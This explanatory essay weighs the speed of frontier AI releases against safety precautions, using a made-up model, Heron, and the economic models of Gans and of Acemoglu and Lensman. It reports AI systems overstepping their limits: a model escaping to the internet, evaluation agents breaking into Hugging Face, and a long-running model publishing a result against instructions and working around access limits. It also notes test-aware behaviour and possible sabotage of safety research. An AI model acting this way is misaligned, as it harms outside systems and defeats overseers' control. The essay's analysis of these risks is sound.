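# How fast to release frontier AI: the trade-off between speed and safety precautions

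## What can be sped up or slowed when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Each must decide how soon to train the next one, let its own staff use it, and offer it to everybody else. Testing and safeguards take time at each of these stages. Waiting for them delays customers' access, loses the company revenue and may let rivals gain on it. If the company goes ahead without them, it may release a model that it can neither control nor withdraw.

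Two kinds of harm recur in the debate. Economic disruption is the loss of jobs, income or bargaining power caused by the spread of AI. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI. The causes of these harms don't fall as neatly into two groups. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes misuse by people, societal disruption, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI adds that each can range from harm to one person to an irrecoverable loss for humanity.

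A company releases a frontier model in stages, opening it to more people and more systems over time, and can speed up one stage while delaying another. This section uses a made-up model, Heron, as an example.

### From pretraining to open weights

Heron begins as a pretraining run. Its developers feed it enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only a team of researchers and engineers has access to Heron at this point. They can stop the run and delete the result, though they would lose the money and time spent on it. But a thief who had copied the weights would keep them whatever the company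 did next. Anthropic has delayed pretraining of one recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

Skipping careful filtering of the training data is hard to make up for later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such filtering as currently the safeguard hardest to strip out of a model after its weights become public. It also lists reliable methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous capability among the things still to be developed. If Heron's developers skip the filtering to save a month, they may have to train the model again to get the same protection.

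The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts tasks repeatedly and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. Heron has to run programs to become good at programming, so it can now act on real computers. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Two months earlier, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Heron can therefore harm people outside the company before any employee has used it for ordinary work. The company can halt the run and go back to an earlier saved copy, but doing so doesn't reverse a break-in.

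The next stage is internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist inside these organisations first. Internal deployment can overlap with development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely while they were still developing it. Employees may connect Heron to the internet, to the company's messages and code, and to the machines that train other models. Its mistakes can affect them and anyone else whose systems it can reach.

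The company can withdraw staff access within the day, and OpenAI has done so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in ways its tests had not caught. It once published a result on a public site although it had been told to post it only internally. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other people had already used the method in their own work. A subtler problem is that Heron may help to build its successor. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised internal model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison a later model's training data. Switching Heron off would not undo any of that damage.

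A limited release gives chosen outside users access before the general public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among its forms. OpenAI planned to give its Astra model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work. This is close to defender-first release, in which people who protect systems get a model before those who might attack them can use it. Heron's exposure now extends to the chosen users and their clients. The company still runs the model on its own machines, so it can watch for abuse and close accounts, but a careless or dishonest tester can do damage before it acts.

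Once Heron is publicly released, anyone who signs up or pays can use it through an app or a programming interface. With a very large user base, many people could misuse the model even if they are only a very small fraction of users. Economic disruption can also begin on a large scale as firms reorganise work around it. The release is formally reversible, since the company can repair Heron, restrict it or take it offline, but users keep the code, text and plans they have already obtained. Competitors may also have trained their own models on Heron's answers, a technique known as distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies as a way for capabilities to spread even from closed models.

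Some companies go one stage further and publish the model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then download, so no later decision by the company can undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases "one-directional". The developer can no longer see how people use the model, and a fix reaches only those who install it. Malicious users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. But open weights also let outsiders check the developer's claims, hospitals or ministries keep sensitive data on their own premises, and researchers study the model's internals. Tse and colleagues also note that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so for now the risk of misuse comes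 mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Why the precautions take time

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, matches precautions to stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access. Each involves work that adding staff can't always speed up.

Capability tests measure the most dangerous things a model can do, and alignment tests measure whether it breaks rules when it has the chance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and brought in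 experts to try the model against well-defended software. To test alignment, OpenAI set up decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures from a simulated environment, where a good score is weaker evidence than it appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that results before deployment do not reliably predict risk after it. Testing a model that works unattended for days is also slow, because each trial may take days.

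Misuse filters include the refusals that developers train into the model and separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Developers build them by repeatedly attacking them, fixing the weaknesses and testing again. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one in twelve for other safeguards to stop. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards across the industry about half the time when they had ten attempts. Stricter filters can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's to do this until it had tuned them, including to people defending computer systems.

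Outside evaluation is even slower. Evaluators need access, computing power, and time with the staff who know how the model was developed. One member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, as Charnock and colleagues report. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's part alone takes six people four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI signed on 16 November and released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day, which was consistent with the agreement because the assessments concern training and internal use. But a four-month assessment can't be a condition of every release at that pace.

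Monitoring mainly takes computing power rather than calendar time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Protecting the weights and the machines around them is ordinary engineering on a large scale. ICT Business' *OpenAI Pauses Testing of Astra Model* reports that for Astra this meant isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some resumed quickly, but many stayed paused for weeks.

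A company can gather all this evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea earlier in development. It proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the industry's earlier frameworks dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for Californian and European law, still applies its risk process to externally deployed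 models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

### Fast at one stage, slow at another

Suppose Heron's developer considers three schedules, all with invented dates in 2027.

| Step | Fast throughout | Slow to the public | Slow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts | 4 January | 4 January | 4 January |
| Reinforcement learning starts | 1 April | 1 April | 1 August |
| Staff start using Heron | 1 June | 1 June | 1 October |
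| Chosen outsiders get access | 15 June | 1 October | 1 November |
| Public release | 1 July | 1 December | 1 December |

Heron goes on sale on 1 December under both of the last two schedules, so a customer could not tell them apart, but they are very different inside the company. Under the schedule that is slow to the public, staff have Heron for six months before anyone can buy it, and may use it during that time to build something stronger. The delay maintains the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. Under the schedule that is slow in training, Heron's full abilities arrive four months later for everyone, including staff. Only this schedule is pacing in the strict sense, which means developing AI more slowly than is possible, but without stopping.

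A company can slow one stage of AI development while moving quickly on another, so a headline that it is "slowing AI" is not very informative. In autumn 2026 OpenAI stopped some training for 11 days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but it put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A week later, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff alarm about stronger, unreleased models at both companies. A company can also delay only the release, as OpenAI did when it postponed an open-weight reasoning model for a second time. Its head of open-weight research said the bar for such a model was high and the team needed more time, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its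 open weight reasoning model again*.

### What does an extra month buy?

The benefits and harms of an extra month's delay, and who they fall on, depend on the stage at which it is added. A month added before reinforcement learning can be used to isolate the machines better, which protects, among others, strangers whose systems a model might otherwise break into. The developer is the first to lose, because its chips sit idle and it falls behind competitors, and everyone who would have benefited from Heron waits a month longer. A month added between internal deployment and public release can be used to improve misuse filters. This protects the likely victims of misuse but makes would-be users wait, including some who would have used Heron to repair their own defences. It does nothing to prevent a theft of the weights or an accident inside the company, and it leaves another month in which either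 could happen. A month added before the weights are released openly is the last chance to find out what a determined person could make of the model by retraining it.

The value of a month's delay also depends on how it is used. If the company runs tests that could change the decision, it gains information. If it only holds the model back, others gain time to prepare, provided they know what is coming. Some faults appear only in use, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. This is one reason OpenAI favours iterative deployment, the release of gradually stronger models so that developers and society learn from each.

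## Why do some people who fear AI still want early release?

Some supporters of iterative deployment think AI could end in catastrophe. In 2023 OpenAI promised to operate as if the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, were existential. In the same statement it argued for deploying in small steps, saying that mistakes do less harm while the stakes are low. A company that released nothing until it had built a very powerful system would have to get that one release right without practice.

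Four separate arguments support this position, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. They don't all favour the same decision. The argument from defence, for example, mainly supports training stronger models soon rather than selling them soon.

### Four arguments for moving early

One argument is that public use reveals faults that tests miss. Staff can only test Heron, the made-up model, in situations they have thought of. Users will put it in others, and some will try to make it misbehave. Some harms are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the risk of a model manipulating people is difficult to evaluate before deployment. This is plausible, since whether a message persuades someone depends on who they are and what else they have read. The argument only works if somebody notices the fault, the company can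 still fix it, and finding it through use doesn't do too much damage.

A different argument concerns everyone outside the company. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. A school that meets a mediocre chatbot one year can rewrite its exams before it meets a good one. Strictly, this is a case for small steps and not for early ones, because a company could take the same steps a year later. Speed matters because development continues during the wait. If OpenAI trained three models and released only the third, the public would face one large jump instead of three smaller ones. (The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related point about models that a developer withholds but keeps using, which a later section takes up.)

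Companies may not be able to release AI in small steps, though. Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. Trager doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from each other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since given that doubt some support in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023.

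Early release also brings benefits sooner. If Heron helps people write software or understand a diagnosis, each month of delay leaves them without that help. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points to numerous studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers, while many of the feared harms remained uncertain. He also warns that the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. One study he cites found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. But implant makers feared lawsuits, not a few months' wait for tests. Most of a model's benefits are still available after a delay, but what an irreversible accident destroys can't be recovered. The argument for early release is much stronger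 if earlier AI would save many lives, which a later section considers.

In an essay published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki writes that the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI systems. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is a narrow window in which to use the best ones to secure critical systems. He expects that defenders will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. A careful developer that stopped training might then have only models too weak to stop a stronger attacker.

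Pachocki immediately qualifies his argument, writing that the need for defence must not "become an excuse for recklessness". He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out while working, is becoming less reliable as the models improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra, which is awkward timing but doesn't refute his argument.

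A harder problem is that a model is only useful for defence if its owners can trust it. A company that rushes training and ends up with a misaligned model has added to the threats it meant to defend against. The argument is also weak support for public release, which gives attackers the same model. It better supports giving defenders a head start, which is covered in its own section.

### From GPT-2 to a general policy

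Iterative deployment became OpenAI's policy gradually, and the company and its former staff now disagree about how it began. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and it published a much smaller one as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

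In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position and adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions until it reached the full model. The February version was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter. In August, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters, half the full number. It planned to publish the complete model a few months later unless its research partners found a problem or somebody misused the August version. One group of partners, at the University of Texas at Austin, was studying whether people could detect the model's output after someone had retrained it for a particular subject. OpenAI explained in a report quoted by VentureBeat that staggering the releases left time for risk analysis and that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones.

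According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the report found no malicious use of the versions then available. The report also mentioned five other groups that had replicated the full model while OpenAI was still withholding it. OpenAI eventually released the full model.

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 through a programming interface, starting with a private trial. Unlike GPT-2, the model stayed on OpenAI's own machines. By 2023 the company had made this practice a general principle. It wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and planning without experience was very difficult. But it also said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment outweighed the benefits.

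Two years later OpenAI based the principle on a theory about how AI develops. If AGI arrives in one sudden leap, the company wrote, people can only rehearse for that moment, and it makes sense to treat today's models with more caution than their abilities warrant. If AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI said it had come to believe that progress is continuous, and gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, overcautious approach.

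Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and objected publicly. According to Nolan, he said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. He also worried that the new account of the past was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are alarmists and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release. He called this "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced AI.

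The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of OpenAI's motive. OpenAI cited misuse at the time, and a forger or spammer could misuse GPT-2 however AGI eventually arrives. His account of the sequence of events is weaker, because OpenAI adopted the staged plan only three months after it first decided to withhold the model, although it had published a small version from the start. It is harder to tell whether the caution was excessive. Nobody found malicious use, which fits OpenAI's later view, but that finding was about partial versions released under observation. The five replications suggest that withholding the model gained months at most.

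Brundage's point about the burden of proof matters more than the history. A company that says it learns from deployment must still decide what to do before it knows whether a model is dangerous. It can release the model unless someone proves it dangerous, or hold it back until someone shows it is reasonably safe. Both count as iterative deployment, but they can lead to opposite decisions about a new kind of model. The continuous view doesn't settle which is right, because even steady progress eventually reaches systems whose first serious mistake does great harm. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi thought OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. The Decoder observed that learning from products also suits a company that sells them. That is a reason to check OpenAI's evidence carefully, though it doesn't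 make the evidence wrong.

### What has use taught that testing had not?

The fullest early account is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Brundage co-wrote. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI had worried mostly about influence operations, meaning organised campaigns of misleading political content. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, many of them for other purposes, such as spam advertising for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected so many of them.

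Experience also led OpenAI to reconsider one of its safeguards. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, were the greater risk. OpenAI also found that existing academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built new measures and used them to clean the training data of later models.

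A more recent case is OpenAI's long-running model, which repeatedly worked around limits on its access during internal use. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in real use. OpenAI also found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, a new monitoring system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions the system missed to be of low severity.

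These are real discoveries, but OpenAI is describing its own practice in both cases, and neither account shows that longer or more imaginative testing would have missed them. A tester could have thought of medical spam. But OpenAI learned from actual use which of the many imaginable abuses people attempted, and how often, which is difficult to learn any other way.

The long-running model is also weak evidence for early public release, because only employees were using it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. A staff-only trial largely avoids that risk if the model stays inside the company's systems, but this one did not always stay there.

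Developers have learned much less from use about how their models affect society as a whole. After almost two years of selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI knew of copywriters who had become far more productive, and of some jobs lost and created, but it admitted that it didn't understand the net effects well. Several internal studies of social impact had "raised more questions than answers". Releasing a model isn't enough to learn its effects, because somebody has to collect the data and have something to compare them with.

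Experience with one model may also not apply to the next. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. For example, ten million harmless conversations with a model that can't design a pathogen are almost no evidence that a model with that ability would be safe.

### Does information come from waiting or from use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models this disagreement mathematically. Each of the model economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. A sector that has already switched then has probability η of being unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable tool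 does more harm when people misuse it.

The crucial assumption is that if the technology is dangerous, the disaster arrives at an average rate of λ per year, whether one sector has switched to it or all of them have. Every year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that there won't be one, and the probability μ that the technology is dangerous falls according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ). In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

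A planner acting for the whole of society should let a sector switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster).

The right-hand side shrinks as μ falls. Sectors with little potential for harm should therefore switch first and more dangerous ones later, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors can't switch back and that yearly damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

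Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. Faster improvement makes the eventual damage larger, and when most of the gains lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If damages are small relative to output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. They ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution, and the 40 and 60 years should not be taken as forecasts. For example, they set their starting probability at 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses.

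They also show why companies would move faster than the planner. A firm that adopts the technology keeps the extra output but bears only part of the damage, so it switches too early. A developer deciding when to release Heron has the same incentive, because it receives the revenue while much of the harm would fall on other people.

Gans reaches a different answer because he assumes that information comes from use. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding this out by the end of the first period equals the share of full use that society has allowed. If nobody uses it, nobody learns anything, and if everybody uses it, the truth comes out. Let full use bring a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. Suppose society can stop in the second period. Full use from the start is then worth

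b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first part, b − μd, is the gamble taken in the first period. The rest is the benefit of carrying on if the technology has proved safe.

Put b at 1, d at 5 and δ at 0.9. A planner who expects to learn nothing should refuse the technology once the chance of harm is above 20%. A planner who learns by using it should accept a chance of up to about 32%, because the information is worth an expected loss in the first period. (Gans's manuscript prints the general threshold with a minus sign where its own algebra gives a plus. The 32% follows the algebra.)

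Gans then varies both assumptions. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the right amount of use in the first period, compared with a world without learning. An optimist here is a planner who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| | Society can stop using the technology | Society can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Information comes from use | Use it sooner | Optimists use it more slowly; pessimists may use it sooner |
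| Information comes from the laboratory | No change | Optimists use it more slowly; pessimists don't change |

The models differ on where information comes from and whether society can stop. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use might teach more or might increase the risk. Gans answers that laboratory work shows a technology's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour in response. His examples in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, are the harms of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

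The two models suit different harms. Evaluators can test under controlled conditions whether Heron gives useful help with a biological weapon, and nobody would want to learn this from use. But they can't learn in a laboratory how Heron will affect the job market for translators. Gans's case for speed is therefore most convincing for gradual social harms and hosted models, and least convincing for mass-casualty misuse and open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Neither model accounts for how releasing one system can affect how soon the next one arrives, which matters a great deal for frontier AI.

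### A trial release in numbers

A small example shows how much the kind of harm matters. Suppose a technology at full use yields 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years, and future benefits count as much as present ones. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a single loss of 20 units in its first year of use and everybody then stops using it.

The company has three options. It can release the technology fully and immediately. It can run a first-year trial at 5% of full use, then release fully if nothing goes wrong. Or it can spend the first year on laboratory tests, with no users. Assume for now that both the trial and the tests always reveal the truth.

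| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | 10 | 1 − 20 = −19 | 7.1 |
| Trial, where harm scales with use | 0.05 + 9 = 9.05 | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 | 8.05 |
| Trial, where even 5% use can cause all the harm | 9.05 | 0.05 − 20 = −19.95 | 6.15 |
| Laboratory tests | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |

If harm scales with the number of users, as it roughly does for spam and bad advice, the trial is clearly better than full release. It reduces the possible loss from 20 to 1 and gives up almost a year of benefit. But a small trial could do all the damage if a single user designed a pathogen or the model escaped from its developer's control. In that case the trial is the worst choice in the table, because the company gives up most of a year's benefit and gets no protection.

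Laboratory tests beat the better kind of trial by 0.05, but only because the example assumes the tests are perfect. Any harmful technology they missed would go on to full release and cause its loss a year later. The argument that use reveals hidden faults therefore depends on how often the tests miss them. If they miss more than about one harmful technology in 38, the trial is the better choice. If they miss more than about half, the company would do better to skip the tests, release at once and keep the extra year of benefit.

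The trial's value depends on a similar assumption. In Gans's model, 5% of full use has only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful technology. A trial that unreliable is worth about 6.2 here, less than full release, even when harm scales with use. A small trial is valuable only if close monitoring and a good choice of users make it much more informative than its size suggests. A company that gives Heron to a few customers and waits for complaints learns little from the trial.

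The size of the possible harm matters too. If the loss were 200 instead of 20, full release would be worth −10.9 and the more dangerous kind of trial −11.85. Laboratory tests would still be worth 8.1, and the trial whose harm scales with use 7.15. But the zero in the laboratory row also assumes that testing is harmless, which is true only if the company can contain the model during the tests. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

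Some economists would build this choice into regulation. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then use the results to decide whether to allow the system or withdraw it. They argue that taxing developers for expected harm would not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Both proposals work much better for harms that grow with use than for harms that don't.

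### Did ChatGPT's release shorten the time to prepare?

Critics of early release argue that, beyond any harm from the model itself, a release can speed up AI development. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, the fastest growth of any technology at the time. In the critics' view, this success showed other technology companies and investors that such systems could make money. They argue that rivals then hurried to catch up, investment grew, and stronger models arrived sooner than they otherwise would have. As a result, they say, institutions had less time to adapt, although the release was supposed to give them more.

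In 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. Its 2023 statement listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the costs that could make it change its approach to deployment. In 2025, it called the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, in which people who expected AI to progress continuously saw a chance to learn about safety and those who expected a sudden leap saw a setback. This misses the point made by critics of early release, because even someone who expects continuous progress can object to a release that speeds it up.

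One of the better replies from supporters of early release is that secrecy would not have lasted. Five groups replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it, and researchers elsewhere already knew how to build large language models. But GPT-2 was small by later standards, so its replication is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would have spent billions to compete with ChatGPT without having seen the demand for it.

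Another reply is that the launch alerted the public as well as competitors. Within four months, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose one if the labs refused. Such a letter would probably have received little attention if only researchers had used chatbots. If the companies had developed the same systems privately, the public might have had more years before powerful AI arrived, but might have spent most of them unaware that it was coming and so unable to prepare for it. Still, the letter didn't produce a pause, and the investment continued.

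The critics are probably right that ChatGPT accelerated competition. The size of the effect is very hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept it private. But even a small effect could change the decision. In the example above, laboratory tests that catch four out of five harmful technologies are worth 7.72, which is 0.33 less than the trial whose harm scales with use. If publicity from the trial sped up rivals and so raised the chance of a later loss of 20, an increase of less than two percentage points would cancel the trial's advantage.

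The charge also applies to some releases more than others. A company gives its rivals much more reason to change their plans when it reveals a new ability or a new market than when it releases something similar to what others already sell. By September 2026, companies already felt pressure to keep racing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow down on their own and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Another ordinary product adds little to that pressure, but a public demonstration that AI can automate AI research might add a great deal.

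A company can also learn about a model with less publicity. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model by limiting use to a small number of employees, without a launch. A monitored trial with chosen outsiders can provide much of the same information about faults, though rivals may hear of it. Such a trial can't give schools, employers and legislators the experience of living with the technology, so anyone who wants early release mainly for their sake has to accept more of the risk of acceleration.

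## How does economic disruption now differ from catastrophe later?

One argument for early release depends on a distinction between AI harms that society can discover through use and then remedy, and harms that it can't. On this view, present models mainly affect jobs and firms. A translator who loses work to Heron suffers a real loss, but she can look for other work, the government can compensate her, and legislators can change the rules once they see what is happening. Such remedies would do little after a model had helped somebody start a pandemic or had escaped its developer's control. Proponents conclude that developers should release merely disruptive models quickly, but hold back any model that could do irreversible harm until they have proof that it is safe.

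This is one answer to Brundage's worry about the burden of proof. People who want to delay a release have to show that the model is dangerous, unless its abilities exceed some threshold, in which case the developer has to show that it is safe. The position works only if someone can tell whether a model has passed the threshold. It also assumes that models can disrupt jobs before they can cause a catastrophe, and that someone will help the workers who lose out.

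| | Economic disruption | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can society undo it? | Partly, through new jobs, compensation and new rules | Often not |
| How does it grow with use? | Roughly with the number of firms that adopt the model | One user or one escaped model may be enough |
| What evidence is there? | Payrolls and surveys, a few months behind events | Tests, near misses and smaller incidents |
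| Who bears the loss? | Mostly workers whose tasks AI can do, while others gain | Potentially anyone, including people who never used AI |
| What is the remedy? | Support during or after the change | Prevention |

How a harm grows with use matters most for the timing of a release, because a small trial limits only the harms that grow with the number of users, as in the trial-release example. Job losses grow this way, because if only a few firms can use Heron, only their employees risk losing work to it.

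Economic disruption is more reversible than catastrophe, but the difference is easy to overstate. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites evidence that Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerical or production work, had fallen 16% behind similar workers in pay by 2007. Society as a whole recovered and grew richer, but a clerk who was 45 when the change began may never have recovered. Her loss is reversible only in the sense that others could compensate her for it, whether or not they do.

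### Where OpenAI and Amodei draw the line

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes two schools of thought. The first sees AI as a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society will have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. OpenAI puts AI at "around today's capability levels" in this category and wants it to spread everywhere, with minimal new regulation for most developers, open-source models and almost all uses. The second expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen. In that case, OpenAI says, ordinary regulation may achieve little, and it expects to work closely with several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It treats as obvious that a developer must have a dependable way to align and control a superintelligent system before deploying it.

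OpenAI is mainly discussing regulation here, and light regulation doesn't oblige a company to release quickly. OpenAI also acknowledges the economic harm, saying that the transition may be very difficult in some ways and that the basic socioeconomic contract may have to change.

The weak point is the word "today's", which referred to November 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. If the lightly regulated category moves up with each new model, it will eventually include the systems that the second school worries about. If it stays fixed at the November 2025 level, it excludes Astra, and somebody needs a test for what else it excludes.

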